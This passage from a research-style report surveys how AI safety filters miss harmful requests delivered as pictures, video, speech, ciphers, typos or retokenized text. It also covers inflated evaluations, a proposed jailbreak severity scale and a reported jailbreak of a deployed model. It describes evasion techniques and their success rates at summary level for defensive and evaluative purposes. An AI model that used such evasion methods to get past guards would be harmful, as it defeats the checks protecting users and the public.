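Images and speech are not much harder than typed text for guards that can read them. Video is harder, and the average catch rate of 42% overstates how well the systems detect harmful videos. Two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, caught nearly all the harmful videos, but they also flagged about half of the blank videos that Wang and colleagues used as replacements. Without these two, the average falls to 31%. MiMo-V2.5, the best of the remaining systems, caught 65% and flagged no blank videos.

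The guards scored much higher on video with text or speech, which suggests that they often detect the harm from the words. If so, a good score on videos with harmful speech is weak evidence that a guard can detect harm in silent footage.

Unlike text-only guards, these guards receive the video, and training can improve how they judge it. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o as guards, using text, images and audio but no video. Block rates on harmful video still rose, from 13% to 46% for Qwen3-Omni and from 15% to 51% for MiniCPM-o. Training on video doesn't guarantee a good result, however. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were trained with video safety data, but they caught only between 8% and 31% of the harmful videos in this test, which came from a collection the guards had not seen. These figures could go out of date quickly, unlike the zeros recorded for text-only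 guards.

### Differences between harm categories

The four best systems in *Omni-UBench* were right about 90% of the time on clearly harmful subjects such as illegal activity and fraud. Their accuracy was 73% on medical, legal and other professional advice from an unqualified source, and 55% on a mixed category of sensitive topics such as ethics and politics. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to unclear boundaries, since the right answer in these categories depends on context and company policy. The figures combine all the channels, so they don't show whether moving a request into a picture or a recording makes a category harder.

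Every request in CSR-Bench includes a picture, and the benchmark groups its safety requests by the kind of mistake a model could make. On average, the 16 models responded safely to 70% of requests that could expose private information in the picture, 60% of those that required detecting a hazard, and 40% of those that sought practical help with causing harm. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at detecting hazards, at 83%, but responded safely to only 41% of the requests for harmful help.

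A large benchmark can still have too few examples in some categories to compare them. Of the 8,187 pairs that Palaskar and colleagues collected, 266 are unsafe pairs involving explicit sexual material, but only 39 are unsafe pairs involving drug abuse. If a filter blocked about half of those 39, its true block rate for that category could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 66%.

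## How much do filters miss when the text is encoded, altered or reformatted?

Encoded and altered text reaches a text filter, unlike the words in a picture, so how much the filter misses depends on how well it can interpret the text. In one test, 15 small open guard models missed on average 7% of harmful requests in plain English, 17% of the same requests with typing errors, and 70% of them in cipher. These rates measure only the filter's failures, and the model behind it may not be able to read the ciphered requests either.

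### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model or guard model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) explains that a common kind of tokenizer gives a string its own token if the string occurs often enough in the training text. As a result, a frequent word is usually one token and a rare word is split into several.

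Suppose the parent asks about kitchen cleaners but types "kitchne". The tokenizer probably has no token for the misspelling, so it splits the word into two or three fragments. A person still recognizes the word, but the guard receives a different series of numbers, which may be rare in its training examples. A cipher changes almost every token in the request.

Large models often recover the meaning of altered text. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) describes a likely mechanism. Models process many word fragments in ordinary text, so their early layers learn to combine the fragments into something close to the whole word. But a model that recovers the meaning may still not refuse as usual. Wolf and colleagues kept the letters of harmful requests the same and changed only how the text was split into tokens. Against one open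 model with 7 billion parameters, splits found by a deliberate search got past the model's refusal training 40% of the time. In the models they studied, these splits made the internal signal linked to refusal harder to detect, while the topic of the request stayed as detectable as it was with random splits.

Users of an ordinary chatbot can't choose how their text is split into tokens, because the service's tokenizer always splits the same text the same way. The experiment changes only the tokens, so it is clean evidence for mismatched generalization.

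The effect of a cut also varies widely. Wolf and colleagues tried 526 single cuts across 20 sentences and measured how well a model could predict a set continuation after each one. The median cut made the continuation about 10% less likely, and the worst made it about 56 times less likely. A tester who tries only one alteration of each request could easily miss the few that have a large effect.

Altered text also causes errors in filters for other languages. The remaining errors in *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, came mainly from altered spellings that broke up its tokens without changing the meaning. Six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of its labels, but this fell to 3.0% when software first restored standard characters. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), altered Chinese characters lowered the moderation accuracy of 12 language models by about 6 points.

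### Fifteen guards and five kinds of change

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 models on 100 blatantly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Thirteen of the models were dedicated guards, and the other two were versions of a general model prompted to act as guards. The study then changed the requests in four ways: typing errors, camouflaged keywords (respelled but still recognisable to a reader), ciphers, and veiled expressions, which hint at the subject through euphemism or metaphor. A separate test placed the requests inside program code.

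Most of these classes had several variants. In the table, the first column of figures averages over the variants, and the second counts a request as missed if at least one variant got past the guard. Both are averages over the 15 models.

| Form of the harmful request | Missed, average variant | Missed, worst variant for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 7% | (one variant) |
| Typing errors | 17% | 31% |
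| Camouflaged keywords | 18% | 42% |
| Veiled expressions | 30% | (one variant) |
| Inside program code | 61% | 92% |
| Ciphers | 70% | 92% |

The second column is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying would achieve. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of all guard downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025, missed 1% of the plain requests. With the worst variant of each request, it missed 20% of those with typing errors, about 30% of those with camouflaged keywords, and all of those in cipher.

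Bassani and Sanchez doubt that most of the guards' safety training included ciphers. Filters can still catch encoded content if it is decoded first. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught 7 of 100 encoded harmful prompts as they arrived and all 100 after software decoded them. Veiled expressions are a different problem because they are written in plain English, and the guard has to infer what the user is hinting at.

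### Guards that block whatever looks unusual

Four of the guards, all from IBM's Granite Guardian family, seemed hardly affected by typing errors or camouflage. They still blocked 99% of the harmful requests. But they also blocked many harmless requests with the same changes, so the picture looks different when both rates are set side by side:

| Form | Granite Guardian: harmful / harmless blocked | Discrimination | Other 11 models: harmful / harmless blocked | Discrimination |
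|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 99% / 2% | 98 points | 91% / 0% | 90 points |
| Typing errors | 99% / 22% | 77 points | 77% / 1% | 77 points |
| Camouflaged keywords | 99% / 42% | 57 points | 76% / 6% | 70 points |
| Inside program code | 58% / 27% | 31 points | 32% / 15% | 16 points |
| Ciphers | 64% / 61% | 3 points | 18% / 18% | 0 points |

With typing errors, Granite Guardian and the other guards ended up equally able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, although Granite Guardian's ability had fallen further. As that ability fell, the Granite models raised more false alarms, while the others missed more harmful prompts. Granite Guardian was worse than the others at telling the prompts apart when keywords were camouflaged. With ciphers, neither group retained much of this ability, and many guards blocked nearly everything in a given cipher or nearly nothing, regardless of what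 the prompt asked.

Granite Guardian also did best on veiled expressions, missing 6% of them compared with 39% for the other models. This may be a real strength, but there were no veiled harmless requests to check whether the model wrongly flags those too.

Newer systems have the same weakness. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers, including general models asked to judge prompts. Its disguised prompts covered both changes of form and persuasive framing. The median specialised filter wrongly flagged 50% of harmless requests disguised in these ways, while the median general model flagged 14%. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95% of the disguised harmful prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones, a difference of 13 points. GPT-5.4 caught 86% and flagged 12.5%, a difference of 74 points. However, general models are slower, and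 the closed ones cost far more to run.

Training on altered text can reduce misses, but some false alarms remain. An early version of the guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) missed 67.5% of harmful requests altered in one particular way, because its training examples used a slightly different version of that alteration. The released guard missed 12.5%, although other changes to its training may explain part of the improvement. It still flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests in Russian, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones.

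### Familiar prompts and new ones

A guard can also do well on a test because its training included the same prompts or very similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91% of the public prompts correctly but only 34% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, from 56% to 50%.

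Accuracy on the public and new prompts isn't directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets nearly all the harmless prompts right. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51% to 25%, but Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its detection rate fell little, if at all. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's detection rate fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

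Even that fall is hard to interpret. The new prompts use business or research settings to make requests look legitimate, and some seem harmless. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information). I expect most policies would allow that question.

 Young's prompts are also in plain English, so the fall is a failure to judge unfamiliar wording and not a coverage gap between forms.

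Bassani and Sanchez used harmful requests from a collection that had been public since 2023, so the 7% miss rate on plain text may be too low. Harsh and colleagues, who tested only unaltered English, show how much the choice of collection matters. The five best guards they tested caught 99% or 100% of the samples from HarmBench, but only 62% to 80% of the toxic text from an everyday source. A miss rate on encoded text therefore means little without the same guard's miss rate on the same requests in plain text.

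### Requests that the model cannot read

A change that defeats the filter may also defeat the model. Leaving aside any check on the answer, the attack success rate is a product of two shares:

attack success rate = share of harmful requests that pass the filter × share of those that get a harmful answer

Block rates show only what share of attacks evade the guard. Bassani and Sanchez call this share the "attack success rate", but they warn that evading the guard doesn't necessarily produce a harmful answer.

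In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), five small open models with no added defence gave harmful answers to an average of 1.3% of encoded or altered harmful prompts. Even if a filter let through 92% of such prompts, the attack success rate would be only about 1%. The 1.3% figure doesn't distinguish between prompts the models couldn't read and prompts they read but refused. This matters because a better model might be able to read the prompts that these models couldn't.

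In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much getting past a model's refusals damages its answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, got past the refusals with eight known methods, and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax", the share of normal accuracy lost, ranged from almost nothing to 92% and was no smaller for more capable models.

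Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different result with newer models. Across 28 methods, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. The results may differ partly because 19 of these methods used ciphers, while none of the eight that Nikolić and colleagues tested did. Models that decoded the questions better answered many more of them correctly, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

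A request that the main model can't read is therefore only temporarily harmless. If a company upgrades that model but keeps the same guard, encoded requests that the guard already missed may become dangerous, even though its block rate hasn't changed.

Pictures of plain words offer less of this accidental protection, because models that accept images can usually read them. Zhang and colleagues tested pictures and two structured text formats on Pixtral-12B, an open model. Without a guard, it gave harmful answers to 60% of requests shown as pictures, and to 60% and 51% of requests rewritten in the two formats. WildGuard blocked fewer than a third of the rewritten requests, which lowered the harmful answers to 44% and 31%. With pictures, the two text-only guards left the rate at 59% and 61%. The model could clearly read the rewritten requests too, so unusual text formats don't always confuse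 a model as a cipher might.

### From small open guards to commercial filters

Most of these miss rates come from open guard models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, tested in English. Bassani and Sanchez left out commercial filters, and so did Young, because the providers' terms restrict adversarial testing. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five specialised commercial systems, some of which caught almost nothing in encoded text. But they had no access to the filters that the main AI companies build for their own models, and neither did Waibl and colleagues in later work.

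Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, applied each of their 28 methods to 25 harmful biology prompts and ran the results through the company's deployed classifier. Most methods almost never got past it. Some complex ciphers did so 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third. One method evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced performance by less than 5%, but it left the question in plain text, so it was not an encoding.

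The 92% miss rate for ciphers on small open guards is therefore a poor estimate for a filter like Anthropic's. The comparison is limited because Anthropic's classifier classifies the question and answer together, while Bassani and Sanchez's guards had only the question. The test also covered only one harm category, and with 25 prompts, the true evasion rate could be about 10% even if the score were zero.

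Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guards, ranging from 110 million to 20 billion parameters, and found no clear relationship between size and the share of harmful text caught. A buyer therefore can't assume that a commercial filter does better because it is larger. The open-guard results are a good guide to which kinds of encoding, alteration and reformatting a buyer should test, but finding a commercial filter's miss rates requires testing that filter.

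## When does a coverage gap become a serious safety failure?

A coverage gap becomes a serious safety failure when the main model answers a harmful request that the filter missed, and the answer helps someone do harm that they could not easily have done otherwise. A filter can miss every harmful request in a particular format without causing harm, because the model may still refuse them. If the model does answer, the answer may contain only information that a search engine would supply.

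Zhang and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the main model. They put the same guards in front of three open models and sent each model the same 100 harmful requests as pictures. They also measured each model's attack success rate without a guard, which is the undefended baseline.

| Main model | Harmful answers with no guard | With WildGuard (reads text) | With Llama Guard 3 (reads text) | With GuardReasoner-VL (reads text and images) |
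|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8% | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 60% | 59% | 61% | 2% |

The two text-only guards passed every picture to the main model in all three systems, so the differences of one or two points between their columns and the "no guard" column are chance variation. The number of additional harmful answers this allowed varied greatly between systems. Compared with the guard that could read pictures, WildGuard let through 57 more harmful answers from Pixtral but only four more from Qwen3-VL.

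WildGuard cut the attack success rate on Pixtral from 45% to 0% for typed requests. A company that tested only typed text would have good reason to trust it.

An undefended baseline is harder to get from a hosted model, because the provider may run its own filter. Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 harmful requests in one structured format, and Anthropic's filter returned an empty response to between 82% and 93% of them, whichever defence the researchers had added. Because of that filter, the attack success rate was close to zero even in the runs that were supposed to have no defence, so the researchers could not measure what another defence would add.

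### Refusals counted by source

A tester who runs the guard can also find out which component refused, without sending any more requests. Zhang and colleagues counted the guard's blocks by searching the stored answers for its fixed refusal message. They then used an AI judge to find refusals among the remaining answers, and calculated:

guard's share of refusals = guard blocks ÷ (guard blocks + model refusals)

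With InternVL3 and the harmful pictures, the system with GuardReasoner-VL refused all 100 requests, and the guard itself made 99 of those refusals. The systems with text-only guards refused 91, but their guards made none of those refusals, so the similar totals don't mean the guards were similarly good.

A guard that blocks a high share of requests doesn't necessarily prevent much harm, since the model might have refused them anyway. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests with both InternVL3 and Pixtral, but it lowered InternVL3's attack success rate by only 5 points, from 5% to 0%, compared with 45 points for Pixtral. A tester therefore needs the model's attack success rate without the guard as well as the share of requests blocked.

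Refusal counts can also make a system look safer than it is, because some answers begin with a refusal and then help. In one test with 100 reformatted requests, WildGuard blocked 28 and the judge found that Pixtral had refused another 35, for a total of 63 refusals. A separate judge classed 44 of the 100 answers as harmful. Fourteen answers were in both counts, so a report that gave only the refusal rate would have counted them as successes.

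### Evaluations that show the filter too much

WildGuard accounted for 0% of the refusals for pictures and between 41% and 45% for requests rewritten in two structured formats. Zhang and colleagues raised its share to 99% for the same rewritten requests by changing only the text that the guard received.

This can happen because a test usually stores both the original request in plain words, which the judge needs to assess the answer, and the rewritten version that an attacker would send. The main model receives the rewritten version, but the testing software also has to pass some text to the guard. If it passes the original, the guard is tested on a plainly worded request that no real attacker would have sent.

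WildGuard blocked more than three times as many requests when it received the originals, and the attack success rate fell from 25–48% to 1%. Compared with the undefended models, the guard actually lowered the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, while the inflated test showed a drop of 38 to 59 points. A published results table would normally describe both tests the same way.

The same mistake can make other kinds of defence look more effective than they are. ECSO prompts the main model to check whether its own answer is harmful. If the model flags the answer, ECSO has it write a new one from a caption of the attached picture. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 points when it had the original requests. When it had only what the attacker sent, the rate fell by 3 points, which could easily be chance.

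To find the source of this inflation, Zhang and colleagues gave the original request to one step at a time on two open models. In the two cases where the overall inflation was largest, most of it came from the step that writes the new answer. The model was then responding to a plain harmful request, so the test no longer measured the attack. Giving the request to the harm check changed almost nothing, though they had predicted that this step would explain most of the inflation because it makes the decision.

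SemanticSmooth, a defence that rewords each request several times and chooses among the answers by vote, showed no significant inflation. Its protection comes from the rewording, which always started from the attacker's version. The defence cut InternVL3's attack success rate from 57% to about 2% for one structured format, but left it at about 30% for the other.

It isn't clear how many published results have this problem. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other testing tools and one widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the original request and the attacker's version together without marking which is which, so a programmer could easily pass the wrong one to a defence. But they found no published figure that had been inflated in this way, and the only confirmed example is their own ECSO test. A red team can rule out the error by saving the exact text that each guard received.

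### Losses that appear when the main model changes

A company that tracks only its total refusal rate could keep a useless filter for years. Suppose it runs InternVL3 behind WildGuard and tests the system with harmful pictures. It records 91 refusals and seven harmful answers out of 100, and concludes that its safeguards work. Then it switches to Pixtral and keeps the guard, which treats the pictures exactly as before. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, refusals would fall to 36 and harmful answers would rise to 59.

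Retraining the same model could have a similar effect if it weakened the model's refusals. The company would probably blame the retrained model, which would be less safe, but the filter was supposed to cover that kind of failure. If the company had counted the filter's blocks, it would have known from the start that the filter could not do so.

Public safety scores can also combine the two sources. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) rates models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tests closed models through their makers' services, which may include filters, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker would face, but it means that closed models' scores may reflect protection that open models' scores exclude.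 The launch article covers refusals by the service and by the model in a separate section, but the index gives each model a single score.

Customers who don't run the guard themselves can't search for its fixed message. Zhang and colleagues cite Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who distinguished guard blocks from model refusals by observing systems from outside. Their method had an average F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so an outside auditor may be able to separate the two fairly accurately. The company that runs the system can separate them exactly, with almost no effort.

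### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The attack success rate counts harmful answers but doesn't measure how much harm each could do. It also depends on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same stored answers to four AI judges, the rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed mainly about answers that had the outline of an attack but not the dangerous content.

For cyberattacks, Anthropic published a draft scale in July 2026 that tries to grade the danger of a jailbreak. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, scores each jailbreak on four axes:

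| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many different tasks does it work on? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
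| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It took specialists months to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

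The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if one particular output is dangerous enough on its own, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another unfixed one makes it much worse. The rule prevents a company from calculating a high score and then arguing for a lower one, although the company could still score the axes too low initially.

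Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, it would have helped attackers a great deal. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a model that finds it today gives attackers nothing new, and the score falls to zero even though the model does the same thing.

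A jailbreak can also get past a filter without reaching the content the filter mainly exists to stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a safety margin. The company classes a jailbreak as minor if it reaches only requests within the margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. A red team that measured only block rates would still record a gap, and would have to read the answers to learn that the jailbreak had caused little harm.

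### A hypothetical coverage gap on the scale

Suppose a company has a text filter that can't read pictures, and a model that will answer questions about software flaws when they appear in a photograph. The gap would score high on breadth because any question that someone can type can also appear in a picture. Ease of weaponization would also be high because taking a photograph requires no skill with AI. Discoverability would be close to the maximum because the makers of text-only filters generally state this limit in their documentation.

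The capability gain depends on the model. It is zero if the model refuses every harmful question in a picture, or if its answers only repeat what a free scanner would report. In either case the whole finding is CJS-0, even though the other three scores are high.

Now suppose the company upgrades to a model that can find flaws no other tool can, and that answers questions written in images. The filter and the gap are unchanged, but capability gain could go from zero to the maximum, and the finding could become one of the most severe on the scale. The score rises here because the company's own model improved, whereas in the Log4Shell example it fell because other tools caught up. A gap that scores CJS-0 therefore needs a new score whenever the main model changes.

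The CJS scale would work badly for some other harm categories. A threat or a message that encourages self-harm can do serious damage without giving anyone a capability beyond existing tools, so every gap in those categories would score zero under the current rules. Anthropic designed the scale only for cyberattacks, so this isn't a fault in the draft, but it is a reason not to use the scale for a whole safety policy.

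Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a cybersecurity article, also objects that the draft's four axes leave out where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The article compares the draft with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, which ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. US federal agencies long relied on CVSS scores to set repair deadlines but now use a system that considers this context. The article also argues that AI companies shouldn't own the scale that grades their products. Its author helped found a competing scoring project, but the point about deployment is still sound.

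Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to adopt it. They also warn that developers grade the jailbreaks in their own models and have a reason to understate them, because a successful jailbreak is embarrassing. Capability gain can be understated because someone has to choose which existing tools to compare the model with.

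*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes four axes for the US government to use. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth partly covers deployment, but it doesn't measure what the agent has access to.

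No single scale has become standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November 2026, modelled on CVSS. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The proposed system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

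Anthropic drafted its scale after a dispute over severity took one of its models offline for nearly three weeks. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and a report of the bypass reached the US government. On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

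The government treated the bypass as a national security matter. CNAS reports that officials described it as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that they acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access to the model. They had some reason to doubt the safeguards. According to CNAS, Fable 5's own documentation reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

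Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing new. It tested less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that many could identify the same software flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

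Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, argued that the controls harmed US cyber defence because the behaviour in question was ordinary defensive work that programmers need from a coding model. Willison (2026), a software developer, endorsed her view. Their support is more informative than Anthropic's own account because neither of them worked for the company.

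The severity was still unresolved when CNAS published its analysis on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

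If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the bypass would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, regardless of its scores for breadth or discoverability. That rating is less independent than it looks, because the company wrote the scale after the dispute and made the axis its own defence had relied on the decisive one. Anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check the comparison by repeating the tests, which would be a better basis for settling severity than either side's description of the jailbreak.

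Later testing was favourable to Fable 5 but doesn't settle the dispute about June, because the model had the new classifier by the time it was tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July test in which FAR.AI, a safety research group, measured how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Safeguards that hold in one test can still fail. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

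## What closes the gap, and what does each remedy cost?

Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 bypass by training a new classifier, but retraining can't close every gap. The right remedy depends on which of the four causes produced the miss. The table lists six remedies, roughly in the order they act on a request, and shows which causes each addresses.

| Remedy | Content never reaches the filter | Form missing from the filter's training | Harmless parts that combine | Filter weaker than the model |
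|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the form | Yes, for that form | Yes, for that form | Yes, if a part needs that form | Yes, for that form |
| Restore standard characters and decode | No | Yes, for known encodings | No | No |
| Extract words from pictures and speech | Yes, for words | No | Only if the filter gets all the words together | No |
| Use a guard that reads every channel | Yes | Only for forms in its training | Partly | No |
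| Screen the answer | Yes | Yes, if the answer is in plain text | Mostly, within one conversation | Partly |
| Screen the model's reasoning or internal activity | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |

### Refusing, decoding and extracting

The simplest remedy is to refuse forms that the product doesn't need. A company whose chatbot only books appointments can switch off image uploads, so that no picture can get past its filter. But this also stops every harmless picture, so it makes sense only for a form that few customers use. It works better for channels, such as image uploads, than for unusual text, because software can easily recognise an image file but has to guess whether a string of odd characters is a cipher, a serial number or a line of code. Granite Guardian's many false alarms on harmless ciphers give an idea of how much harmless text such guesses could block.

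Other software restores standard characters and decodes text before the filter reads it. This takes little compute because it mostly follows fixed rules, and it can work very well, as it did in the *Reflex-Guard* test. Zhang and colleagues' inflated tests also show what a perfect decoder could achieve, because WildGuard blocked nearly every request when it received the plain originals.

Real decoders do worse because they recognise only the encodings built into them, while a capable model can follow a new rule that the user explains in the same conversation. Decoders also don't help with euphemisms, which are already in plain English. If a company cleans up only the filter's copy of a request, the filter and the model may still interpret the request differently. The company could avoid this by passing the cleaned-up text to both, as Handley and colleagues proposed for network traffic, but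 the changes might damage program code or names in other scripts.

For pictures and speech, a company can extract the words and pass them to its existing text guard. This would probably have caught most of the pictures in Zhang and colleagues' test, which showed plain writing that WildGuard blocked when it arrived as text. The guard should check the extracted words together with whatever the user typed, because otherwise a request split between the two will look harmless.

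Extracting text doesn't help when the harm isn't in the words. A photograph of two bottles of cleaning fluid may contain no text except brand names. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that a transcript of speech likewise leaves out a hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. Deliberate distortion can also defeat extraction, as it did with image spam.

### Guards that read every channel

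A guard that receives the picture itself avoids these losses. One such guard cut Pixtral's rate of harmful answers to pictures from 60% to 2%. Developers usually build these guards by taking a general model that already accepts several kinds of input and training it to give a safety verdict instead of an answer. Three recent guards use this approach with different training data.

In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built OmniGuard from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts text, images, video and audio. They collected more than 210,000 samples that already had safety labels and gave each sample and its label to a larger "teacher" model, which explained why the label was right. They then trained OmniGuard to produce the label, the harm category and the explanation.

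To test whether the explanations helped, the researchers trained another version on the labels alone. The explanations added only one or two points to the average F1 score in each channel. They mattered more for inputs that combine channels, where training on labels alone made the guard less accurate than the untrained model on two of three tests, while training with explanations improved it on all three.

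The researchers also left one channel out of training at a time. F1 on the missing channel was at most 3.4 points lower than when it was included, so much of what the guard learned about harm carried over. This is encouraging for companies that have plenty of labelled text but little labelled video.

GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on 181,000 samples in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate step-by-step reasoning written by larger models. In the second, it was trained with rewards on difficult samples, chosen because repeated attempts at judging them produced both right and wrong verdicts. The guard received half a point for correctly judging the request and half a point for correctly judging the model's response. Long-winded reasoning reduced the reward only when both verdicts were right, so the penalty didn't encourage shorter reasoning on cases the guard was getting wrong.

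*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used far more data but only text and images. Its 1.5 million training samples include images alone, images with a request, and images with a request and a response. Three existing guards judged the requests and responses, and the researchers used their frequent disagreements to sort the samples into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, with disputed cases in between. People checked 4,500 of the samples and found 94.3% correct.

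The table gives the average F1 scores each team reported for the larger versions of its guard, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Guard | Training samples | Text | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 210,000 | 77% | 75% | 81% | 66% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 181,000 | 82% | 92% | 81% | 86% |
| SafeAtlas Guard | 1.5 million | 84% | 80%, mostly with text | Not tested | Not tested |

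The rows can't be used to rank the guards, because each team used different tests. Some of the scores are probably also higher than the guards would get on new material. GuardReasoner-Omni's 92% for images comes from five collections, four of which also supplied training samples. In video, it scored 90% and 96% on two collections it had trained on and 69% on one it hadn't, although other guards also did poorly on that one. SafeAtlas Guard had a different advantage, because its developers could set its blocking threshold separately for each test.

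The audio averages cover an even wider range of scores. OmniGuard scored 88% on written prompts read aloud by a computer, but 44% on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. GuardReasoner-Omni scored about 100% on two audio tests and 45% on MuTox. F1 tends to be lower when harmful clips are rare, so part of the difference may come from the mix of clips. Still, a company moderating real conversations should not rely on a score from prompts read aloud.

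Independent tests have been less favourable. When Wang and colleagues ran *Omni-UBench*, both OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni missed most of the harmful videos. This type of guard receives the input that a text filter doesn't, but how well it judges that input depends heavily on its training.

### Screening the answer

Most chatbots reply in ordinary text, whatever form the question took. If the parent photographs the question about cleaning products, the answer is still typed text. The main model has already read the picture, decoded the characters or combined the parts, so an output filter can judge the answer without having those abilities. A company with a text-only guard can therefore cover many of its gaps by also running a text guard on the answers.

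The guard still has to judge the answer correctly, and answers are no easier to judge than requests. In the *GuardReasoner-Omni* tests, WildGuard's average F1 was 77% for typed requests and 75% for responses to them.

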